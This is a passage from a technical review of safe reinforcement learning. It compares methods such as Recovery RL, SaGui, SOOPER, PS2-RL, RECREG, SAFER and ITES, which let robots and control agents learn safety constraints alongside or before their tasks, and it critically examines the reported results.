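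The task policy needs the second record, even though the robot didn't move forward. If the algorithm recorded "back" instead, the task policy would learn about "back" but not about "forward", the action it had proposed. Its estimate for "forward" would still come from other places, where going forward brought the robot closer to the goal. It could then keep proposing "forward" while the recovery policy kept moving the robot back. With the relabelled record, it learns that proposing "forward" at the edge doesn't bring the robot closer to the goal. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

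Relabelling amounts to treating the recovery policy as part of the environment. If $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, the task policy learns in an environment with

$$P'(s'|s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s'|s,a) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ P(s'|s,a_{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action. Any standard algorithm can train a task policy there. (A shield does the same thing when it gives the agent's proposal the reward that the substitute earned.) The drawback is that this environment changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy does. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that theory for a fixed environment applies if the modified environment stays as it was after the first phase. They keep updating both parts anyway, and leave formal guarantees to future work.

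### What the claimed gains measure

The simulated tests covered six domains. In two, a point moves around obstacles on a plane, and in a third it moves through a maze. The fourth is a shorter maze that the agent sees only through images. In the last two, a gripper must lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any, and in one of these it must also avoid a second arm that moves in and out of the workspace. A violation ends the episode in every domain.

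Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unconstrained SAC and five earlier methods:

- a Lagrangian method, with the critic's estimate as the cost;
- SQRL, which adds a filter on actions to the same objective;
- Risk Sensitive Policy Optimization, whose multiplier falls to zero on a fixed schedule;
- Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, which subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward;
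- a fixed penalty for each violation.

They scored each method by

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}$$

and tuned all of them to maximise this score. The claim that Recovery RL is 2 to 20 times more efficient in simulation means that its score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best earlier method, depending on the domain. It doesn't mean that the agent learned 20 times faster or had 20 times fewer accidents.

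The score is also very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 199 successes and no violations scores 200. With one violation it scores 100, the same as an agent with 99 successes and no violations. A large difference in scores can therefore reflect only a few violations. The separate counts of successes and violations still favour Recovery RL in most domains, since the earlier methods often completed the task about as many times but with many more violations. In the block task with the moving arm, however, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method.

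Both versions of the recovery policy did well in the navigation domains, but the model-free one was much weaker in the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Guided by camera images, the robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The claimed gain in the same score was a factor of 3. The comparison included only Recovery RL, unconstrained SAC and the Lagrangian method, with three runs each instead of the ten used in simulation. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Recovery RL would beat SQRL or a simple penalty on a real robot.

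These comparisons test how best to use a critic, and the results favour handing control to a recovery policy over mixing risk into the task objective. They do not directly test whether an agent should learn safety before performance, because four of the five earlier methods started from the same offline data and pre-trained critic as Recovery RL. The fifth, a fixed penalty, used neither.

The ablations, all on the block task without the moving arm, test the effect of pre-training more directly. Recovery RL did much worse when its critic and recovery policy had no pre-training, though part of that difference may come from the additional training and data rather than their timing. Freezing them after pre-training did much less harm. Performance also held up with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000. Only 363 of the 20,000 contain a violation, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about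 18.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already acting in more than 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was never acting, which suggests that the critic failed to detect the danger.

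### A guide that has never seen the task

A recovery policy helps only in an emergency, and the task policy still has to explore on its own. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) presents SaGui, short for "safe guide", a method whose first phase trains a policy that can also explore safely.

The guide trains in a laboratory or simulator, where violations are acceptable. The environment provides the cost but not the reward of the later task, which may not exist yet. Instead, the guide earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step, plus a bonus for varied actions, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its total cost within a budget. The movement reward is included because random actions alone can leave an agent jittering in place. Without it, the guide was safe but covered much less ground, and the policy that later learned from it needed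 more experience to do well.

For the guide to be useful on the real task, the actions must be the same in the laboratory and the real task, the laboratory budget must be no larger than the real one, and there must be a mapping from real states to laboratory states that preserves everything relevant to future cost. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy within budget in the laboratory is then also within budget on the real task, because its expected cost is the same in both places and the real budget is at least as large.

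But the guide can't perform the task. For example, if the task is to reach a goal while avoiding a threat, the guide observes the threat but not the goal. The second phase therefore trains a new policy, the student, which learns from the guide in two ways.

The first is distillation, which means training one policy to imitate another. The student's reward becomes

$$r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a|s)$$

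plus a bonus for variety. An action that the guide would take with probability 0.5 adds $-0.69\beta$, and one that it would take with probability 0.01 adds $-4.6\beta$. The weight $\beta$ is the student's own Lagrange multiplier for cost, so imitation fades as the student becomes safe. Fixed weights, or weights that shrank on a schedule, made learning slower.

The second is shared control. In the version that worked best, called control-switch, the student acts until it incurs its first cost of the episode, and then the guide takes over until the episode ends. This is less strict than Recovery RL, which tries to switch before anything goes wrong. It suits a budget that allows a few unsafe steps per episode, but it wouldn't prevent a crash that is a car's first violation. The theorem covers only a guide that acts from the start, so it doesn't apply when the guide takes over from whatever state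 the student has reached.

SaGui also differs in how it learns from overridden steps. It keeps the executed action in the record and weights each example by the student's probability of choosing that action, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. If the student would have chosen the action with probability 0.1 and the guide chose it with probability 0.5, the weight is 0.2. The algorithm keeps the weights between a lower and an upper limit so that learning stays stable.

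Yang and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym, using ten random seeds for each. In the easiest task, a point robot faces one hazard, and nothing moves between episodes. In the middle task, a car faces four hazards and four vases, and the goal moves between episodes. In the hardest, a point robot faces eight hazards and a vase, and everything moves between episodes.

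Control-switch was one of only two methods that stayed within budget throughout training. The other, Expert Guided Policy Optimization, relies on an expert policy that can already perform the target task, and its student was unsafe without the expert. SaGui's student learned to act safely by itself and soon earned about as much reward as that method. The alternative to control-switch, which steadily reduces the guide's share of control, went over budget in the two harder environments.

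Two of the baselines also learned safety first. Yang and colleagues pre-trained a Lagrangian version of SAC and Constrained Policy Optimization on the guide's movement reward and cost, then trained the same networks on the real task. Pre-training made neither algorithm safer in the second phase, and SAC clearly struggled to adapt to the new reward. Both algorithms kept their cost constraint throughout, so learning safety first and continuing to optimise for it was not enough. SaGui did better because it kept the guide intact and able to take over.

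The student also learned faster than agents that started from scratch, but Yang and colleagues don't count the guide's training. They argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so the training it needs becomes negligible when divided among them. That may be right for a warehouse robot that gets a new job every week. For a single task, the results don't show whether the two phases together need less experience than learning from scratch.

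### Falling back on a cautious prior

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the first phase has produced a safe but conservative policy, called the prior. The prior may come from a simulator or recorded data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, improves on the prior in the real environment without ever exceeding the cost budget $d$.

The agent learns a model of the environment from its experience, along with an estimate $\sigma$ of how uncertain the model is about each state and action. In practice, it trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as $\sigma$. From this it computes a deliberately pessimistic estimate, $Q_c(s,a)$, of the future cost if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the prior. The estimate is pessimistic because every uncertain step along the predicted path adds $\lambda\sigma$ to the cost. At step $t$, the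 agent may follow its new policy only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

and otherwise the prior acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already used 6, and discounting is negligible. If the model predicts a further cost of 2 and the uncertainty adds 1, the total is 9 and the action passes. The same action in a less familiar place, where the uncertainty adds 3, brings the total to 11 and the prior takes over. As the agent gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and it can go further.

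The new policy trains inside the learned model, so it can try unsafe behaviour without real consequences. Whenever an action would trigger the prior, the simulated episode ends with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from that point. This addresses the problem that relabelling solves in Recovery RL. The agent learns the value of an override and avoids one only if it can earn more reward safely. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect the data it needs to do so.

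Besides a safe prior, the theory assumes that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they can change, that any noise is Gaussian, and that the real environment lies within the model's stated uncertainty. Under these conditions, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, with high probability. A second theorem bounds regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return, summed over all $N$ episodes. Regret grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. $\Gamma$ itself grows with $N$, so the bound on the average regret per episode shrinks only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$.

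Wendl and colleagues use this result to object to some earlier methods, which first explore without reward, purely to enlarge the region known to be safe, and start on the task later. They argue that this first phase wastes experience on behaviour unrelated to the task and permits arbitrarily poor performance. SOOPER enlarges the safe region and learns the task at the same time.

The objection is strongest when the agent explores on the real system. It is weaker against SaGui, whose guide explores in a laboratory. SOOPER still depends on an earlier phase, because someone has to train the prior. In the experiments, the prior was task-specific, so its training had already covered part of the task as well as safety.

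Wendl and colleagues trained priors for five simulated tasks with the wrong dynamics, then let the agents continue training with the correct dynamics. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on every task, and no other method that did so outperformed it. All the methods started from the same priors, so the comparison is a fair test of the second phase but provides little evidence about the first. SOOPER also worked with a prior trained on 2 million recorded transitions, and on a task in which the agent sees only small greyscale images.

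In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior's reward and kept its measured cost within the limit, over five seeds. This is good evidence that the method can work outside simulation, but an average cost within the limit doesn't show that the car never hit a tyre.

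### Simulating the way back

A learned policy is hard to verify, so a guarantee that requires a reliable recovery policy may be of little use in practice. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids this problem with PS2-RL, a method that checks the recovery policy's route from the current state every time the agent acts.

The method starts from a small base set, which is a region around a steady condition. A simple controller provably keeps the system inside this region forever. For a vehicle in a lane, the region could be the states close to driving straight down the middle at 5 metres per second. Proving that the system stays inside a small region is manageable even when computing the whole safe set is not.

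The first phase trains a safe-arrival policy, which brings the system into the base set from elsewhere without a violation on the way. If it arrives safely after $N$ steps, its return is $\beta^N$, and if it fails or never arrives, its return is 0. With $\beta = 0.99$, arriving in 20 steps is worth 0.82 and arriving in 50 is worth 0.61. The policy therefore learns to arrive safely and quickly. The corresponding recursion is

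$$Q(x,u) = b(x) + \beta\, c(x)\, Q(x', u')$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ the control, $b$ is 1 inside the base set, and $c$ is 1 in states that are neither in the base set nor a violation. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn this function.

The safe-arrival policy and the simple controller together form the backup policy, which is then frozen. Before each action, the algorithm simulates the backup policy over a fixed time $T$. If the simulated path avoids every violation and ends in the base set, the current state is safe. A poorly trained safe-arrival policy reduces the number of states that pass this test, but can't make an unsafe state pass. The test is valid only if the simulation is accurate, so PS2-RL needs a known, deterministic model of the dynamics. The control must also have a linear effect in this model.

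In the second phase, the task network proposes a control and a final layer replaces it with the nearest admissible one:

$$u = \arg\min_{v \in K(x)} \lVert v - \pi_\phi(x) \rVert^2$$

$K(x)$ contains the controls that keep the backup route available. The algorithm finds this set by computing how a change in the present control would affect the safety margin along the simulated route, and requiring that the margin not shrink too quickly. These constraints are linear in the control, so the nearest admissible control is quick to compute. This layer changes a risky action only as much as necessary, whereas Recovery RL replaces it altogether.

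The layer is also differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed control. The network can therefore learn from what the system will do after the correction, without relabelling.

Yun and colleagues prove that the combined policy is safe for any task network, even an untrained one, as long as the system starts in a state that passes the test. A safe action always exists because the backup policy's own control is always admissible. The proof covers the exact constraints, but the implementation checks them only at a finite number of points along the route and needs a sufficiently fast control rate. The performance guarantee is more limited, because an optimal solution of the second phase is the best policy only among those the backup policy can certify, a set that may exclude the best safe policy.

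In the harder of the two experiments, a simulated quadrotor with ten state dimensions tries to fly a vertical loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling. It has to follow the loop as closely as it can without crossing the ceiling. Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and tested each result for 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
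| SAC, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| CBF-RL (filter based on a barrier function) | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the learned first phase. Both versions were safe in every episode, so learning the backup policy improved only performance. With the learned backup policy, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%, so the task policy could fly closer to the ceiling. In the other experiment, a simple vehicle follows a winding path that goes outside its lane. Learning the backup policy reduced the sideways error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres, again with no violations, but the vehicle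 kept to its target speed less well.

When Yun and colleagues removed the projection from the trained quadrotor, every episode was unsafe. The task policy had learned to rely on the projection, much as a shielded agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. When they instead used the projection only after training, the quadrotor was safe in every episode, but its tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when it had trained with the projection.

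For the quadrotor, the first phase took 40 minutes and the second almost 13 hours, so learning safety took about 5% of the training time. All these tests used simulators, and the algorithm was given their dynamics. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images and real hardware to future work.

### Training both policies at once

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the two policies of Recovery RL but trains them simultaneously. It also handles safety rules that depend on history. In the game *Seaquest*, for example, one rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single frame doesn't show how long the diver has been on board, so the algorithm tracks this with a small automaton and treats the automaton's state as part of the environment's state.

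The backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. Unlike SQRL and Recovery RL, RECREG doesn't discount later failures, so a long series of small risks can't disappear from the estimate. An action from the task policy passes if the probability of a violation is below a limit $\epsilon_t$, assuming the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy.

That assumption distinguishes RECREG from Recovery RL, whose critic estimates the risk of the task policy and the recovery policy acting together. Suppose that stepping onto a ledge leads to a fall 1% of the time if the backup policy takes over immediately, but 10% of the time under the combined policy. If the risk limit is 5%, Recovery RL would block the step and RECREG would allow it. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL is therefore too cautious.

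But a rule that always assumes an immediate retreat could allow a new risk at every step. RECREG limits the total by requiring the limits $\epsilon_t$ to sum to no more than the total acceptable risk $\epsilon$. Dividing a 5% risk equally over 100 steps allows only 0.05% per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge is usually too strict. They also describe a version that subtracts only the immediate risk actually taken and carries over the rest.

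They also criticise relabelling because the safety layer may wrongly allow an unsafe, high-reward action early in training, and the task policy can then get stuck proposing it. RECREG instead gives every rejected action a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, no action can be worth less than zero, so the task policy has no incentive to repeat a rejected proposal. The convergence proof therefore assumes non-negative rewards. One of the test problems, a media-streaming task, has negative returns, so a value of zero would make a rejected action look attractive unless the algorithm first added a constant to the rewards.

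What RECREG guarantees depends on what it knows in advance. It has three modes:

- In exact mode, it knows the probability of every transition. It computes the backup policy and the safe actions before learning starts, and the agent meets its safety limit from the first episode, provided that a safe start is possible.
- In model-based mode, it estimates these probabilities from experience. The guarantee begins only once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$ times, leaving out a logarithmic factor. $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show up, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error, and $|S|$ is the number of states.
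- In model-free mode, it learns the risk directly. The proof shows that it converges to safe behaviour eventually, if the agent tries everything infinitely often.

For a small problem with 100 states, $H = 20$ and $\epsilon' = 0.01$, model-based mode requires about 400 million tries of each action in each state in the worst case, though the agent may behave well long before then. Still, only exact mode, in which the safety layer is complete before the agent learns the task, guarantees safety from the start. RECREG shows that the two policies can be learned together if early violations are acceptable, but not how to avoid those violations without prior knowledge.

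The main experiments use small problems such as grid worlds and a simplified *Pacman*, with ten seeds per method. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, with some shortfalls in larger problems. Recovery RL and six other methods were less consistent, and often earned less reward when they did meet the requirement. These results come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they describe the final policies and leave out accidents earlier in training.

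In exact mode, RECREG also earned more reward than ProbShield, another method that knows the transition probabilities, on all four problems. On the media-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety probability was 0.951, slightly below the required 0.96 but within the margin of error.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment from images and trains policies inside that model. In *Seaquest*, over five seeds, this version earned more reward than the other methods and kept the violation rate low for both safety rules tested. The formal results apply to this version only if the learned model is accurate enough, which is hardest to ensure early in training.

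## Safe skills at the lower level, the task at the upper level

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, two policies control the agent together at different speeds, whereas a task policy and a recovery policy take turns. In the most common version, as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe it, an upper policy sets a subgoal or selects one of several lower policies, and the lower policy chooses the actions. The upper policy trains on the task reward. The lower policy trains on an internal reward for how well it carries out the upper policy's choice, such as the negative distance to the subgoal.

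A delivery robot, for example, might get a new subgoal every 20 steps, each a little further down the corridor, while its lower policy controls the wheels. Over 500 steps the upper policy makes only 25 decisions, so it is easier to work out which of them led to a reward at the end. The upper policy can also choose a skill, a reusable pattern of behaviour such as closing a gripper around an object. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) caution that it is still unclear what makes a good division and which problems benefit from one.

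### Two places for safety

Safety can be built into the skills or into the choice of subgoals, and either one alone can fail. The floor beyond a glass table is a safe subgoal, but a robot that drives straight towards it will hit the table. Careful driving doesn't help much if the subgoal is halfway down a staircase.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) puts safety at the lower level. An upper policy proposes a subgoal for each agent in a group. A lower-level controller computes the action that leads there, then projects it onto the movements that keep a safe distance from nearby agents and obstacles. Engineers design this controller in advance, so its safety is not learned at all. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a driving system that does the reverse. A rule-based program at the upper level decides when to trigger learned manoeuvres,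 such as a left turn. The system's safety rules are also written by hand.

Hierarchical control doesn't require learning one level before the other, and some methods train both at once. *HumanoidBench* (2024) trains a lower policy for a simulated humanoid and freezes it before training an upper policy, but the lower policy learns to reach for things rather than to avoid harm.

### SAFER: learning safe skills from recorded data

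*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) teaches the lower level about safety first. It builds on *Parrot* (2020), which learns skills from demonstrations of many tasks. Parrot trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random numbers $z$ into an action suited to the current state. After training, typical values of $z$ produce actions like those in the demonstrations. An upper policy then learns to choose $z$, which is much easier than learning to control the robot directly.

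The obvious way to make these skills safe is to leave unsafe demonstrations out of the data. Slack and colleagues argue that this can backfire, because training on safe examples alone does nothing to lower the likelihood of unsafe actions, and flows often give unfamiliar data a high likelihood. SAFER therefore uses both kinds of example. Its first phase maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log p(a_{\text{safe}}|s,c) - w \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}|s,c)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(c|\Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\right)$$

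The first term makes safe actions more likely, and the second, with a small weight $w$, makes unsafe ones less likely. The safety variable $c$ is a list of eight numbers. Another network, $q$, infers it from the last 16 states, $\Lambda$, so $c$ can include information missing from the current camera image, such as the position of an object hidden behind the arm. The last term keeps the inferred distribution of $c$ close to a fixed one.

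Slack and colleagues then freeze the flow, which serves as the skill decoder, and train an upper policy with SAC. At each step, the upper policy picks $z$, and the decoder turns $z$, the state and the average inferred value of $c$ into an action. The upper policy learns only from reward, because SAFER assumes that no cost signal is available for the new task. The agent therefore learns about safety only in the first phase. That phase also teaches the decoder how to grasp, because the safe examples come from successful attempts.

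As a further precaution, every component of $z$ must stay between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. Slack and colleagues choose $\eta$ so that at most a given share of the recorded actions inside this range are unsafe. They also argue that some $\eta$ excludes all unsafe actions if every state has a safe action and the decoder makes all safe actions much more likely than unsafe ones. Their reasoning is that likely actions correspond to values of $z$ near zero.

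Keeping $z$ near zero doesn't guarantee a likely action, because an action's likelihood also depends on how much the flow stretches the space around it. Suppose a robot can pass a post on the left or the right, has seen equally many examples of each, and hits the post if it goes straight. An invertible flow from one number to another either preserves or reverses order, so $z = 0$ corresponds to the middle action, which is straight into the post, and a tight limit on $z$ would leave only unsafe actions.

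### How safe the skills were

The experiments use 40 simulated tasks based on the game *Operation*, in which a robot arm must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. Observations are 48 by 48 pixel images. A scripted policy with added noise supplied 1 million steps of labelled data. For evaluation, Slack and colleagues chose six of the harder tasks and trained an upper policy on each for 50,000 steps, with a limit on $z$ that allowed at most 15% unsafe actions.

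| Task | Success: SAFER | Success: Parrot | Success: SAC | Violations: SAFER | Violations: Parrot | Violations: SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 610 | 6,332 | 2,045 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 51 | 307 | 876 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% | 10 | 13 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 28.1% | 16.1% | 0.0% | 455 | 541 | 2,736 |
| 5 | 54.4% | 33.9% | 0.0% | 1,707 | 2,414 | 2,188 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 7 | 932 | 756 |

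SAC had no skills and learned from scratch. Parrot trained only on safe, successful data, yet it had slightly more total violations than SAC, which supports the argument for including unsafe examples. SAFER had 73% fewer violations than Parrot, though about three quarters of that difference comes from Task 1. On Tasks 3 and 4 the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and SAFER's improvement in success is more consistent than its reduction in violations.

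Neither the safety variable nor the unsafe examples were enough alone. A version of Parrot with the variable but no unsafe examples had 18,481 violations over the six tasks, against 2,840 for SAFER. Without the variable, SAFER's success rate never exceeded 10% on Tasks 2 and 5. (The text puts the full method at 60% or more on both, but the results table gives 54.4% for Task 5.)

The remaining baseline took 90% of its actions at random from SAFER's decoder and the rest from a SAC agent. It had about 23,100 violations, more than any other method, so the skills are not safe under every upper policy. The full method's safety must depend partly on the limit on $z$ or on which skills the upper policy learns to choose. Slack and colleagues don't compare SAFER with methods that use a cost signal during task training, so the results are better evidence for SAFER's way of learning skills than for learning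 safety first.

### Making safe skills useful

A robot's skills can be safe because they cover little of its workspace, so *SLIM* (2024) measures both the safety and the coverage of a robot arm's skills. Its skills were as safe as those of the safest earlier method and covered much more of the workspace. In tests where an upper controller had to move objects to given positions and orientations, it solved both tasks only with SLIM's skills, whether or not they had been trained for safety. SLIM learns its skills and makes them safe before the upper controller learns the task.

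In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) also start with safety but keep updating it during the task. They use demonstrations to learn skills, which are short sequences of actions, and a predictor of how risky a skill is in a given state. The demonstrations contain few violations, and a skill that ended safely may still have come close to one. Zhang and Guo therefore label a skill as unsafe if a violation occurred within its length, and leave the rest unlabelled rather than label them safe. Training corrects for the estimated share of unlabelled skills that are unsafe.

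In the second phase, the agent samples skills from its policy, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, samples again around them, and repeats this several times before it acts. The search does not use reward, so performance depends on the policy producing good skills to begin with. Zhang and Guo report better results than Recovery RL in simulated robot environments.

### ITES: imagining the way to a subgoal

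*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) builds safety into both levels. Its method, ITES, uses a learned cost model to estimate the probability that a location is safe and a learned world model to predict the next state after an action.

The upper policy chooses a subgoal $s_g$ to maximise

$$Q_r(s,s_g) + \beta\,P_{\text{safe}}(s_g|s) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,s_g)$$

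minus a penalty for subgoals that are too far away to reach before the next one is due. $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ estimate future reward and cost, $\beta$ is a fixed weight and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Without $Q_c$, the upper policy sometimes chose safe locations behind an obstacle, which the lower policy couldn't easily reach.

The route to a safe subgoal can still be unsafe, so ITES uses its cost model to check both the subgoal and the path to it. To train the lower policy, it picks a random number of steps $n$, simulates the policy for $n$ steps in the world model, and uses the cost model to assess the state the policy reaches. Gorbov and colleagues found that adding up the predicted cost of every imagined step made training unstable, partly because prediction errors accumulate.

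Checking one random step gives an estimate of the path's average safety, which a brief collision could barely change. If the rollout can last from 1 to 9 steps and only one of the nine states is dangerous, the check has a one-in-nine chance of landing on that state. The rollouts also happen only during training, so nothing blocks an unsafe action when the robot acts.

ITES learns safety alongside the task. It pre-trains its two models on 30,000 random steps, then continues to train them together with both policies. In a maze experiment, the cost model could identify only 20 to 30% of the hazardous states after pre-training and needed about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate.

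In the maze experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" must walk around a C-shaped wall without spending more than 25 of its 500 steps too close to a wall. ITES succeeded 88% of the time and averaged 15.2 unsafe steps. A simpler hierarchy with a Lagrange multiplier succeeded about as often but took more unsafe steps, which Gorbov and colleagues say ITES reduced by 42%. Removing safety from the lower level made the number of unsafe steps more variable, because the ant could get too close to a wall on the way to a safe subgoal. In a harder maze, ITES succeeded only 35% of the time and averaged 183 unsafe steps, within a very generous limit of 200.

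### Safety without progress

Gorbov and colleagues also tested ITES on navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 40 and five seeds. With a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback on its distance to the goal, ITES earned more than the other methods and stayed within the limit. The sparse version gives a reward of 1 only when the robot reaches a goal:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Cost per unit of reward |
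|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 8.64 | 33.5 | 3.9 |
| FOCOPS | 7.64 | 22.9 | 3.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 6.85 | 32.6 | 4.8 |
| MBPPOL | 6.15 | 34.1 | 5.5 |
| CUP | 1.755 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| SafeDreamer | 0.50 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| TD3LAG | 0.07 | 64.7 | 924 |

All the methods except ITES use a single policy and learn reward and cost together. ITES scored highest, but the results don't rule out solving the task with a single policy. FOCOPS, a constrained algorithm, earned 88% of ITES's reward at about two thirds of its cost. The role of imagination is also doubtful here, because the rollout term in the lower policy's objective had a weight of only 0.001, compared with 6 in the mazes.

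Gorbov and colleagues attribute CUP's low cost to the agent staying still, but it reached some goals, so it must have moved in some episodes. TD3LAG, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the standard algorithm TD3, moved but reached almost no goals and exceeded the cost limit.

An agent trained under a cost constraint can easily settle on standing still. Until it finds its first goal, it earns no reward whether it moves or not, but moving adds cost. Any positive multiplier on that cost therefore favours standing still, and an agent that never moves never learns that goals give reward. This can happen even when the budget leaves plenty of room to move, as with CUP, which used less than a third of its budget.

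A low cost doesn't show that an agent has learned to do anything safely. In the C-shaped maze, three of the single-policy methods met the cost limit without ever reaching the goal. CUP incurred almost twice as much cost per unit of reward as ITES.

Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, found the same pattern with a simulated vehicle that had to turn twice in narrow corridors. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had no collisions and no successes. Plain SAC, which has no cost limit, had the same result, perhaps because its reward already included a penalty of 100 for a collision. Their method, SPEIS, succeeded 84% of the time and collided 2% of the time.

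SPEIS trains a safe policy and a subgoal policy together, so it learns safety alongside the task. Its subgoals are roughly halfway to the goal, and training encourages the safe policy to act as if it were heading for the subgoal. After training, the safe policy acts alone. In tests with Safety Gym's car, removing the safety component raised the collision rate from 5.1% to 23.9% and hardly changed the success rate, so the component wasn't making the agent passive.

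### When the lower level doesn't follow

An upper policy can choose safely only if the lower level roughly follows its commands. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an upper policy may learn odd behaviour to compensate for an unreliable lower one, which hides the fault. The book recommends testing the lower-level skills separately.

In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much safety can be lost when the lower level is imperfect. Their example is a quadrotor, whose tilt determines how it moves. They train the upper policy in a simplified model where the quadrotor takes on any commanded tilt immediately. On the full system, a conventional controller has to tilt the quadrotor, which takes time. The upper policy learns safety and the task together, while the lower controller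 is designed rather than learned.

If the policy's probability of failure in the simplified model is at most $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{safe on the full system}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, the gap between the commanded and actual tilt. $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after one step, and $\beta$ is how much a change of command adds to the error. $D$ limits the total change in commands over the flight, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the quadrotor's movement. The proof bounds the difference between the two systems at each step and adds up these bounds. An error that is multiplied by $\alpha$ at every step adds up to $1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots$ times its initial size, which gives the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$.

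For example, if $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $e_0 = 0$ and $\beta D = 0.2$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 93.5% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 77.5% with $\alpha = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. A designer can compensate for moderate tracking error by training with a smaller $\delta$, but in this example that can raise the guaranteed probability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

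In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues tested the trained policy with many settings of the lower controller, using 100 starting positions for each setting. The quadrotor had to reach a goal on the edge of the safe region. It failed only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors.

This supports the predicted trend but doesn't test the bound itself. Because the simulated dynamics contain no noise, even a tiny tilt error is certain to change the next state, so no finite $L$ satisfies the theorem's assumption. The training constraint was also weaker than the theorem's, because it limited the average discounted cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem limits the expected total over the whole flight. A policy that spent 2% of every flight outside the safe region would meet the training constraint and still fail every time.

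## Ranking safety above reward within one policy

A single policy can also learn both objectives with safety ranked above reward, without a recovery policy or a separate level for skills. Reward is then used only to choose among policies that are equally safe, or safe enough. Learned policies are almost never exactly equally safe, so the choice of policy depends heavily on how "safe enough" is defined.

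### From ranking policies to ranking actions

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all policies and $J_1, \dots, J_m$ the objectives, starting with the most important. Each objective in turn keeps the policies that come within $\epsilon_i$ of the best remaining score:

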